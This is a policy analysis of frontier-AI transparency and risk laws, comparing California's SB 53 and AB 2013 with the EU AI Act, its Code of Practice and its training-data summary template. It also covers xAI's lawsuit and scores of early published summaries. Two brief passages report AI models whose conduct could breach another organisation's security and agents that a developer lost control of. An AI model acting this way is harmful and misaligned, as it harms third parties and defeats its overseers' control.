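The state laws and Article 55 both apply to a few large developers and to severe risks. They differ mainly in who decides what counts as enough. The table uses SB 53 to represent the state laws and includes the Code of Practice alongside Article 55.

| | SB 53 | Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers using over 10^26 FLOP; the main duties also require revenue over $500 million | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or that the Commission designates |
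| Risks | Mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage from one incident | Large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society |
| Who sets the standard | The developer | The law, in general terms; under the Code, the developer chooses its criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them to the AI Office |
| Outside evaluation | The developer describes its approach | Required under the Code, with two exceptions |
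| What the public can read | The framework, apart from redactions, and summaries of risk assessments | Summaries, if necessary to assess or reduce the risks |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €2 billion trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Its published framework covers all ten topics, but weakly. Under the framework, hacking ability counts as dangerous only if a model can shut down a national power grid unaided. The developer promises two days of in-house testing, and outside testing only when it considers this useful.

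The tests show that the model can break into ordinary company networks. This capability is below the framework's threshold, so the developer adds no safeguards, reports the result honestly and releases the model.

California could not fine the developer for this release, because it can act only if a company omits a required topic, misleads people, fails to report an incident or departs from its framework. The result in New York would probably be the same. In Illinois, the result would largely depend on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who only compares the company's conduct with its framework would find nothing wrong.

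In the EU, the Commission could fine the developer up to €60 million even though the developer kept every promise. The Commission could argue that two days of in-house testing is not state of the art and that the developer failed to mitigate a systemic risk. It would have to prove both points, but the developer could not defend itself just by citing its own framework.

### Promising little

This example illustrates the main objection to laws like SB 53, which is that a company can avoid liability by promising little. A stricter competitor that promised four weeks of outside testing but allowed only three could face a penalty of up to $1 million, despite having tested its model far more thoroughly. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low floor because companies need only adopt "a voluntary safety plan" of their choice, which they can change as needed,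 and not violate it or lie about it.

Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the binding document. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. A false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk would be illegal in either document, but SB 53 only requires Anthropic to follow the compliance framework.

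Supporters of disclosure reply that public pressure will discourage weak promises. Researchers, customers and journalists can compare the frameworks, and a company with a two-day test would look careless next to its rivals. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's commitment to pause development under certain conditions, is a useful test. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, criticised the change for making the release of unacceptably risky models more likely. The reviewers became more positive after a closer reading, partly because Anthropic had added regular risk reports and kept its existing safeguards. Disclosure let outsiders see and understand the change, but the company still dropped the promise.

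Audits are a stronger reply if auditors can judge the framework itself as well as the company's compliance with it. That requires some agreement on what a good framework contains, which supporters of disclosure say does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a similar problem with OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, whose risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on prerequisites the proposal does not state. Illinois has given itself until 2028 to work this out, and its first audits may show whether two years was long enough.

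The last argument is that disclosure is a first step, and lawmakers can tighten the rules as they learn more. Some evidence already supports this. Illinois added audits less than a year after California passed SB 53. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

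SB 53 provides for only limited revision. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. New definitions could change who has to publish a framework, but stronger requirements for its contents would need a new law.

Anthropic has also changed its position. In June 2026, eleven months after its transparency proposal, it said it was "time to go beyond transparency" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). The framework Anthropic (2026) published that month would require tests for catastrophic risks and, within six months of a law's enactment, regular review by an independent evaluator. It also sets out ways for a government agency to block or deter the release of dangerous models.

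In 2025, Anthropic treated the early state of evaluation science as a reason to start with disclosure. It still describes the science as young and acknowledges that no mature group of independent evaluators exists, but it now proposes to require outside evaluation and to use public money to help develop the evaluators.

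## The case that the minimum is too low

Some critics of the AI Act want providers to disclose more about their training data, while others want more providers to assess and reduce risks. These complaints come largely from different people, and addressing one would do little to address the other. For example, telling a newspaper which of its articles a developer copied would not protect it from a cyberattack.

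### Demands for a more detailed summary

The Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" public summary of training content but left the AI Office to decide how much detail is enough. Two groups published their own templates in late 2024, before the Office had chosen one.

Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024) wrote *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* for Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation, which both campaign for a more open internet. They wanted a summary of training data that would help researchers and the public as well as rightsholders. Providers would list every dataset, with its size, owner and share of the total. They would also explain how and why they filtered the data, give their legal basis for using personal data, and describe how they recruited people to label examples.

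The French proposal dealt only with copyright. Bensamoun and Ferreira (2024) made it in *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation*, written for the council that advises France's culture minister on copyright. They compared training content to ingredients and a developer's processing methods to a recipe, and argued that only the recipe was a trade secret. Providers would therefore publish the address of every web page they had collected, with the date, unless the content was free of copyright or openly licensed.

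The French task force had seen that, without such a list, developers responded to questions about suspected copying by telling rightsholders to name the works and the sources the developers had taken them from. Rightsholders usually have no way to know the sources.

| | Warso and colleagues | Bensamoun and Ferreira | Final template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped websites | The top 5% or 100,000 domains for each type of data, with their weights | Every page address and collection date, or only domains for open content | The top 10% of domains |
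| Datasets from others | All, with sizes and shares | All, with identifiers where available | Names of public datasets above 3%; mostly general descriptions of the rest |
| Licensed content | The source, the licence and whether it is exclusive | Whether agreements exist, and in which sector | Whether agreements exist, and for which types of data |
| Filtering and selection | Methods and reasons | Not required | General measures against illegal content only |

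The French authors Bensamoun and Ferreira agreed with the AI Office that providers could keep the names of their licensing partners secret, but the two sides disagreed about the word "summary". The European Commission reasoned that listing individual works would go beyond what a summary requires. Bensamoun and Ferreira had argued in 2024, against developers who wanted to list only their main data sources, that the Act's recitals ask for a summary that is comprehensive in scope and limit only its technical detail. They also thought a full list would be manageable, because a company that can train a model with billions of parameters can produce a list of billions of addresses.

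Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) credits the final template for covering every stage of training and for sorting data sources much as the blueprint did. Its main objection is to the list of domains. The template requires a higher percentage of domains than the blueprint, but it asks for them "in a representative manner across all modalities" instead of separately for text, images and other types of data.

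Suppose a company scrapes a million domains, 20,000 of which supply images. If it listed the top 10% for each type of data, it would have to name 2,000 sources of images. If it made a single list, text-heavy websites could take all 100,000 places and a photo agency might not appear. If it ranked domains by file size instead, video sites could push out newspapers. The template does not specify a unit for comparing different types of data.

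Open Future also expected companies to give vague answers about data processing. A company could comply with the template by writing that it used appropriate, state-of-the-art filters. A researcher studying gender bias would then learn nothing about how the company had balanced its data.

### The rightsholders' response

In its letter *Creative & cultural sectors signal profound concerns* (May 2025), Creativity Works!, a coalition of publishers, broadcasters, film producers and sports leagues, criticised the draft template for requiring providers to name only datasets that made up more than 5% of the training data. The coalition warned that companies could split datasets to stay below that figure, and that the rule would have concealed the use of Books3, a collection of pirated books.

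The AI Office lowered the figure to 3% of public datasets for each type of data and prohibited splitting datasets. These changes address the complaint about evasion, but probably not the one about Books3, which holds about 100 gigabytes of text, or roughly 25 billion tokens. The company in the earlier example, with a cut-off of 270 billion tokens, could leave Books3 out without splitting anything. It would still have to describe its smaller public datasets in general terms.

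On 30 July 2025, six days after the template came out, 40 organisations of authors, performers, publishers and producers rejected it in IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), saying it would not provide sufficient transparency about most of the works used in training. The German journalists' union DJV said the AI Office was giving authors "stones instead of bread", according to the European Federation of Journalists' *AI* (2025).

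Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025), an economics think tank's analysis, defends leaving small publishers off the list, arguing that developers cannot negotiate with millions of website owners and that, for a small site, the cost of agreeing a licence may exceed the fee. This is reasonable as an argument about licensing revenue, but it does not help a small publisher that opted out of training and wants to know whether a developer respected its choice. Bruegel also warns that concentrating on the largest sources may bias training data against smaller languages and cultures.

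### Shifting the burden of proof

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament voted by 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, for a resolution on copyright and generative AI. According to the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, Parliament asks the Commission in the resolution to propose a rebuttable presumption of use. If a provider had not met the resolution's transparency requirements, courts would presume that it had used a claimant's protected works unless it proved otherwise.

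Those requirements go well beyond the template. *MEPs issue report on copyright and AI*, an article from SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reports that the members wanted an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training. It comments that this "doesn't sound entirely realistic".

The resolution does not bind the Commission, which defended the template in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). It promised to monitor how the template works, revise it if necessary, and explore other ways for rightsholders to get the information they need. It was also finishing a study of a central register of opt-outs, which would use digital fingerprints to recognise works wherever they appear.

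France tried to act alone with a bill that would create a presumption of use of cultural content, which the Senate passed on 8 April 2026 (Sénat, *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels*, 2026). Bothorel's *Amendement N°AC9* (2026) would have exempted providers that comply with Article 53 of the AI Act, but members of the National Assembly rejected it. Under the bill, a provider could therefore complete the EU template perfectly and still face the presumption. The Assembly was due to debate the bill on 19 November but ran out of time, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026).

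A presumption would help rightsholders more than a longer list of domains would, because even a complete list does not prove that a developer copied a particular article. The presumption would also give developers a reason to keep good records, since they would need them to prove they had not used a work.

### Risk duties for every provider

The other complaint is that most providers do not have to assess their models' risks. Philipp Hacker, a German law professor, raised it within days of the political deal in December 2023. In Verfassungsblog (2023), he called the minimum standards "extremely weak" because they consisted of transparency and limited copyright rules. He observed that developers were building smaller models that could do more, citing a recent Mistral model.

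In April 2023, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, argued with support from other civil-society groups that lawmakers should regulate general-purpose models throughout their development. A developer chooses the data and the design, and the companies that later build on the model cannot easily undo those choices. Parliament took a similar view in its Article 28b.

Opponents replied that such duties would cover models that pose no serious danger. *The EU AI Act needs a definition of high risk foundation*, a forum post about Parliament's draft, objected that the draft made no distinction by capability and would apply even to models as trivial as GPT-J, a small open-source language model from 2021. The Commission's later guidelines have weakened this objection by setting an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP of training compute for general-purpose models. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters,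 and training it on about 400 billion tokens took roughly 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, so a rule for all general-purpose models would now normally exclude it.

The cost of testing a model depends on what the duty requires. Generating 2,000-token answers to 10,000 standard questions with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 chip could do in less than a day even at a twentieth of its peak speed. But standard questions mostly show how the model responds to plain requests. To find out what a determined attacker could get from it, the developer needs specialists, whose time may cost a start-up more than training the model did.

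The safety gain is also uncertain. If people can already download a more capable model, testing a weaker one for help with hacking may prevent very little harm. The case for basic testing is stronger for faults specific to one model, such as a tendency to rank women's job applications lower, because the existence of a better model does not protect the people affected. Testing would also give the AI Office evidence it largely lacks now about models below the systemic-risk threshold.

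### How many models exceed 10^25 FLOP

Hacker (2023) also thought the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 was too high. He knew of only GPT-4, perhaps Gemini, and one or two other models above it. He proposed 10^24, which would have added GPT-3.5 and the Claude and Bard models then on the market.

The number of models above the threshold has since grown quickly. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) counted eight in August 2024, from seven developers: Google, Meta, OpenAI, Mistral, NVIDIA, ByteDance and Inflection. By early 2025 there were about 20, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). These counts rely heavily on outside estimates. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found that only one of the models available in the EU in July 2024 had officially reported training compute above the threshold.

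The total is almost certainly higher in late 2026. A final training run at the threshold costs about $11 million at the chip price assumed earlier, and many companies can afford that. A fixed threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. This partly addresses Hacker's complaint, but models below the threshold have improved too.

### Capable models below the threshold

Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the eight models in the 2024 count, has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly four times the threshold. In December 2024, within five months of that model's release, Meta released Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters that Meta described as similar in performance. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so it took roughly 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is well below the threshold and the same as the example firm's first model.

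DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is a more striking case because it roughly matched OpenAI's o1, one of the newest models, on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek trained R1's base model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. The further training that produced R1 added little to this total.

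Distillation can widen the gap between compute and capability. A small model trained to imitate a large one gains some of its abilities, but the small model's compute total excludes the compute used to produce the large one.

The count also leaves out the computing a model uses while answering. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before they reply, and often do better when they have longer. If a user lets a 70-billion-parameter model write 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000, it uses a hundred times as much computing on the question, but its training compute stays at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company can also run many copies at once or give the model better tools. The Code's second-tier evaluations are supposed to detect what a model can do with such help, but they apply only to models already in that tier.

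Providers may also optimise models to stay just under the threshold without making them any less dangerous, a concern that *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* describes.

Hacker's figure of 10^24 would have covered both Llama 3.3 and R1. It would also cover a dense model with only 12 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which a hobbyist can run on a good home computer. The final training run would cost about $1.2 million on the same assumptions as before. The developer would need a safety framework, a Model Report and, under the Code, usually outside evaluators. Lowering the threshold without lightening the duties would therefore affect small companies most.

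### The Commission's powers to fill the gap

The best argument for using compute as a threshold is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. Nobody can measure a model's abilities that early, and if the developer publishes the weights, a dangerous ability discovered after release is very hard to contain. *Training Compute Thresholds* also notes that compute is only one of several ways to identify systemic-risk models under the Act, although it was the most concrete one at the time.

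The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the Commission can also adopt benchmarks that would trigger the presumption of systemic risk alongside compute. In principle, the Commission could use these powers to apply the systemic-risk obligations to a model like R1 without applying them to small developers whose models are unremarkable.

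The Commission has not used its power to change the threshold, which was still 10^25 in the official text after the July 2026 amendments. It is less clear whether the Commission has designated any model below that figure.

To designate a model, the Commission needs evidence that it is unusually capable. The first-tier duties produce little such evidence, so it will often come from people who use the model after its release. The legal test may also be harder to meet than it appears. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets Article 51 as requiring a model both to have high-impact capabilities and to present a systemic risk as the Act defines it, so a provider could accept that its model is very capable and still contest the designation.

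### Other ways to choose the models

Google told lawmakers in October 2023 that compute, training data and user numbers were all unsuitable as threshold criteria. Each of the main alternatives to compute would suit some duties better than others.

| Trigger | When the provider knows | What it could miss | Duties it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Small, efficient or distilled models | Early notification and planning for tests |
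| Measured capability | After testing | Abilities the tests fail to bring out | Safeguards against misuse, security for the weights, limits on release |
| Number of users | After release | A dangerous model with few users | Incident reporting, and checks for discrimination, manipulation and other harms at scale |
| Company revenue or research spending | Before training | A small company with a dangerous model | Safety frameworks, internal controls, whistleblower protection and audits |

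Capability is closest to what lawmakers care about, but the Act measures it against the most advanced models, and that standard rises every year, while the danger of a given ability may not change. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is no safer because a newer model can do it better. A capability trigger would therefore need fixed levels for particular dangers, like the risk tiers in companies' safety frameworks. Someone would also have to test each model before the trigger could apply, and a developer would have an incentive to do the tests badly.

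User numbers are a good measure of how many people a flawed model could affect, and the Digital Services Act already relies on them. But they are a poor guide to catastrophic misuse, since one competent attacker is enough to cause it. Users of an open-source model are also hard to count, because the developer cannot see who runs the copies.

Company size is a suitable test for duties that apply to an organisation instead of a single model. California's SB 53 already uses revenue, along with compute, to decide which developers have its main duties. Research spending might be a better test than revenue, because a start-up can spend investors' money on very large models long before it sells much. Either test would spare small firms and cover a large company's efficient models as well as its biggest ones. But a revenue test could miss small companies with very capable models, such as DeepSeek,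 a fairly small company that produced one of the most capable models of early 2025.

Lawmakers could combine these triggers. For example, they could require anyone who trains a model with more than 10^24 FLOP to run a short set of official tests, and apply the full second-tier duties only if the results exceeded a fixed level. The example firm would have to test its 70-billion-parameter model, but might then have no further duties. But the firm would not know its duties until training was over, when it had already spent about $7 million on the final run and might have promised customers a release date.

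## The case that the minimum asks too much

Other critics think even the first tier goes too far. They argue that disclosure gives away trade secrets, exposes developers to lawsuits and burdens small companies. They also argue that lawmakers should regulate what AI does instead of how developers build it. In July 2025, Meta declined to sign the Code of Practice and xAI signed only part of it.

### Meta and xAI

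Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that it would not sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". According to *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), he also shared the concerns of European chief executives who had criticised the Code, and predicted that it would stunt European companies that build on frontier models.

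Kaplan did not specify which measures he meant, but there are some candidates. The Code normally requires outside evaluators to assess systemic-risk models, while Article 55 lets providers use their own staff. Bruegel argues that the copyright chapter goes beyond EU copyright law by asking companies not to penalise websites in search results for opting out of AI training, although the Code only encourages this.

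A voluntary code can go further than the law, and Meta can comply with the Act in other ways. But Kroet reports that companies that don't sign will face more inspections. Even without signing, Meta still has every duty in Article 53, including the public summary of training content.

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, announced on 31 July that it would sign the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions were an over-reach, according to Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Google had similar worries about the Act but signed the whole Code, as The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports.

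xAI's position reverses the lawmakers' order. They treated disclosure as the light duty that every provider could bear and risk management as the heavy one for a few. xAI accepted the heavy duty and objected to the light one.

There is a coherent case that the minimum asks too much. Providers must publish a summary of their training content, which any competitor can read, whereas Model Reports, which concern dangers to the public, go to the AI Office in confidence. The copyright chapter also restricts what a company's crawlers can collect, which could make its models worse. Bruegel considers copyright the expensive part of the Code because opt-outs reduce the supply of training data and licences raise its price.

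The case is weaker against the Code's transparency chapter, since the information in the Model Documentation Form is also confidential. xAI must still publish the public summary if it refuses to sign the chapter, because the Act requires it.

### California's AB 2013

xAI has made its fullest argument against disclosure in California. The state's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The law covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and companies that substantially modify someone else's system. It exempts some systems used for security, aircraft or national defence.

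The table compares the EU template with the law's twelve topics, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

| | AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets and the top 10% of scraped domains; mostly general descriptions of the rest |
| Size | Number of data points, which can be a range | One of three ranges for each type of data |
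| Types of data | A description of the types of data points in the datasets | Whether the data are text, images, audio or video, with the languages and kinds of content |
| Purpose | How the datasets further the system's purpose | Not required |
| Copyright | Whether the datasets contain protected material | How the provider respected opt-outs |
| Purchased or licensed data | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets | Whether licensing agreements exist, and for which types of data |
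| Personal data | Whether the datasets contain personal or aggregate consumer information | Whether the provider used data from its users |
| Cleaning | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why | Measures against illegal content |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used it | Names of the general-purpose models that produced it, if they are on the market |
| Dates | When the developer collected the data and first used them | When the provider last collected data, and when it scraped websites |

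California covers some topics that the EU leaves out, but developers can answer many of them in a sentence. The EU requires developers to name more of their sources. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Californian summary, for example, groups the data for all its systems into broad categories such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data. A developer could not complete the EU's list of domains with categories like these.

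California makes fewer allowances for small developers. Popular AI notes that AB 2013 has no size threshold and no general exemption for models with public weights. The law also has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California's Attorney General on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. In January it asked the court to block enforcement against it while the case continued.

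The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of xAI's datasets are property because they are valuable while secret and the company works hard to keep them secret. The owner of a trade secret has the right to exclude others from it. Publication ends that right permanently, and California offers no compensation.

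xAI gives the example of a company training a model on legal documents. Most developers would use the courts' own websites, but one might also use a less obvious source such as Justia, a legal information site. If that developer had to name Justia, its rivals could collect the same data.

The First Amendment protects companies from being compelled to say things, even true things. xAI cites a 2024 appeal ruling against a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate content. The company argues that AB 2013 does little for consumers, who want to know how well a model performs, and that the test results it already publishes are more useful to them.

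AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or say how detailed a summary must be. xAI says it cannot tell whether the state wants 100 words or 100 pages.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), he accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He also thought the twelve topics made the law clear enough.

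The ruling on speech was closer. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products. A person might want to know, for instance, whether a developer trained its model on certain medical data. Bernal therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. xAI had not shown it was likely to win on that test, but he saw a "distinct possibility" that it would. Later evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers.

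xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. Judge Bernal has paused the main case until the appeal is over, and the duty to publish remains in force.

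The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, but the court's reasoning could affect other laws. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, while California wants a lenient test for factual statements about products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI on free-speech grounds could endanger SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten them less.

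### How much a summary gives away

xAI's own conduct weakens its claim about trade secrets. It posted a short summary for California "as a precaution" and says that this reveals none of its secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries too. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, observes that if the state accepts such general summaries, it will be hard to argue that the law forces anyone to reveal a valuable secret. xAI replies that the state might reject its summary and demand more.

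Sokhansanj thinks xAI has a better argument about older models, because a company that built one before the law existed could reasonably have expected to keep its data secret. xAI had already released Grok-1 and Grok-2 when Governor Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024. It knew about the law when it released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, though it may have trained them partly on data it had collected earlier.

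The EU template's broad size ranges and general descriptions reveal little to rivals, but its list of scraped domains reveals more. If Justia were among the top 10% of a developer's domains, the developer would have to name it, and a competitor could then start scraping it. Every competitor with a model on the EU market has to publish a list too, so developers learn from each other, but the developer with the most unusual sources loses the most. The list is also the most useful part of the template to rightsholders, so hiding it would defeat much of the summary's purpose.

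Some open developers have completed the template in full, which proves it is workable. But because they had already decided to share their methods, their example is of little use in judging the harm to a company like xAI.

### Lawsuits over training data

A list of sources can also help rightsholders sue, which may be among the legal uncertainties that worry Meta. Lawmakers intended this help, since the summary exists partly to let people enforce their rights. A developer that copied works unlawfully also has little claim to keep its sources secret.

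A developer that acted lawfully has a better complaint, because it still has to pay for its defence. Copyright law also differs between countries. Bruegel thought in 2025 that American courts were moving towards allowing AI training on protected works in some circumstances. A developer might therefore scrape a website lawfully in one country and have its EU summary used as evidence against it in another.

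But rightsholders already sue without such lists and get information through the courts. In a California copyright case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. The judge told its lawyer that this seemed "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

Developers would probably prefer to disclose training data only in lawsuits, where courts often order the parties to keep it confidential. This works for large publishers with lawyers and a good reason to suspect copying. An illustrator or a local newspaper usually needs some evidence before a lawsuit is worth the expense.

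### The cost to small companies

Documentation costs about the same for a small model as for a large one, so it takes a bigger share of a small company's budget. If a provider spends 200 hours on its first-tier documents at $100 an hour, the total is $20,000. At the chip prices assumed earlier, that is about 18% of the cost of a final training run of 10^23 FLOP, but less than 0.2% for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

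The true number of hours could be much higher or lower. Bruegel expects the Code's transparency and safety chapters to add nothing to what developers already spend, because frontier models can fill in the forms. It gives no calculation, and its judgement is about companies with frontier models. AI can complete a form quickly if the company kept good records, but it cannot recover the origin of a dataset that nobody recorded. xAI argues similarly that under AB 2013 the cost of finding and cataloguing the information rises with the age of the model.

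The EU already reduces the burden. Small companies can list fewer domains, most companies that fine-tune a model do not become providers, and open-source providers can skip the technical documentation. In April 2026, the European Commission's list of signatories included 28 companies that had signed the whole Code. Many were small, and one was Mistral AI, which had complained about compliance costs in 2023.

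Secrecy also creates work for downstream providers. If 100 customers each spend ten hours trying to find out how a developer selected its data, they spend 1,000 hours in total, five times what the developer would need in this example. They may still fail, because only the developer has the records. This argument supports the documentation for downstream providers more than the public summary, which many customers will never need.

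### Rules for outputs instead of training data

Another objection is that lawmakers should regulate a model's output rather than its training. Bruegel compares this with patent law, which lets anyone study an invention but reserves its commercial use for the patent holder. Developers could likewise train on anything they can lawfully access, and the law would restrict output that came too close to the original.

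France, Germany and Italy had a similar idea in 2023, when they wanted the Act to cover only systems and their uses. Output rules would let developers use more data and spare them most of the paperwork. They would also remove European publishers' current right to opt out of having their work copied, whatever the model later produces. Adopting them would therefore mean changing copyright law as well as the AI Act.

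xAI's version is that test results tell people more about a model than its training data does. For most users that is probably true. But a test is only reliable if the model did not see the questions during training, a problem known as benchmark contamination. A group of AI researchers told the Ninth Circuit that undisclosed training data can conceal this, as well as personal information and illegal material, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

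Outsiders do need to know about the training data to interpret the tests, as the researchers argue, but a general summary would rarely tell them enough. A developer can list thousands of domains without revealing that one of them contained the answers to a mathematics test.

### The same objections to the systemic-risk duties

Trade secrets are a weaker objection to the systemic-risk duties, because most of the information goes to the AI Office in confidence. Sokhansanj similarly notes that under American laws, companies have less ground for a takings claim if they report to a regulator or can redact what they publish. A leak could do more damage, though, since a Model Report includes the company's development plans for the next six months.

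The fear of lawsuits also applies to safety reporting, but for a different reason. A newspaper is unlikely to learn from a safety report whether a developer copied its articles, but someone harmed by a model could use an incident report in a lawsuit. California's case against OpenAI already relies partly on the company's admissions that it lost control of its agents.

Although the systemic-risk duties cost far more in total, a company that has spent over $10 million on a training run can afford specialist testers more easily than a start-up can, at least until computing becomes cheap enough for smaller companies to cross the threshold.

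The argument for regulating uses rather than models applies in principle to Article 55, which also attaches to models. It is less convincing when the risk is theft of a model's weights or loss of control, because there may be no lawful user to regulate.

Vagueness is a bigger problem in the second tier, where "adequate" cybersecurity and "state of the art" evaluation are even harder to define than the first tier's "high-level summary". A company that mainly wanted clear rules would prefer the first tier, so xAI's choice suggests it cared more about keeping its data secret and free of copyright restrictions.

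The free-speech objection is specific to American law and applies more to publishing than to testing. A broad victory for xAI could threaten SB 53's requirement that companies publish safety frameworks, but it would probably not prevent a state from requiring companies to test their models or protect their weights.

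## Do the published disclosures tell anyone anything useful?

The public training-content summary is the only first-tier document that outsiders can read and judge. Researchers have used the summaries to compare developers, but there is no public record of a rightsholder, a downstream provider or an authority relying on a summary's contents. The largest developers' summaries are among the least informative.

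### The first five summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) was the first systematic assessment. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla, which funded the study. Gahntz had already campaigned for more disclosure, having co-written the 2024 blueprint for a more detailed template.

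In January 2026 the team searched the web, model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports for the summaries that Article 53 requires. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none, but they found four from smaller developers. They also found a file called "Data Summary" alongside Microsoft's Phi-4 model. Its layout resembled the Commission's template, but Microsoft had not labelled it as an Article 53 summary. Microsoft released Phi-4 before August 2025, so it had until August 2027 to publish one.

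The leading companies had published much shorter descriptions. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes everything that OpenAI, Google and Mistral wrote about the training data of their newest models, and each passage is at most a short paragraph. OpenAI's passage on GPT-5 is a single sentence listing public internet data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers.

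Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the rules required, as Blankvoort and colleagues note. Mistral did not reply. The Commission was still assessing whether the newer models had to comply immediately, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*.

### How the team scored them

The team turned the template into 242 checks, which they call metrics. For example, the template has one field for the provider's name and contact details, which the team checked separately. They scored each check 1 for sufficient information, 0.5 for partly sufficient and 0 for insufficient or missing, then multiplied the score by a weight for the importance of the question.

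Each check counts towards one of two scores. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness covers whether a reader can easily find, navigate and understand it. The team gave both scores to each of eight sections, seven from the template and one for the document as a whole, then combined them into overall percentages and letter grades.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
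|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Apertus came first because its developers followed the template closely and marked the fields that did not apply. SpeakLeash, a Polish project, lost points for sending readers to research papers for details of its public datasets. Hugging Face left out the field for commercially available models that had generated synthetic data, and put the information in the next field. In the Phi-4 file, Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by saying that it follows the law on personal information. The file had no section on user data.

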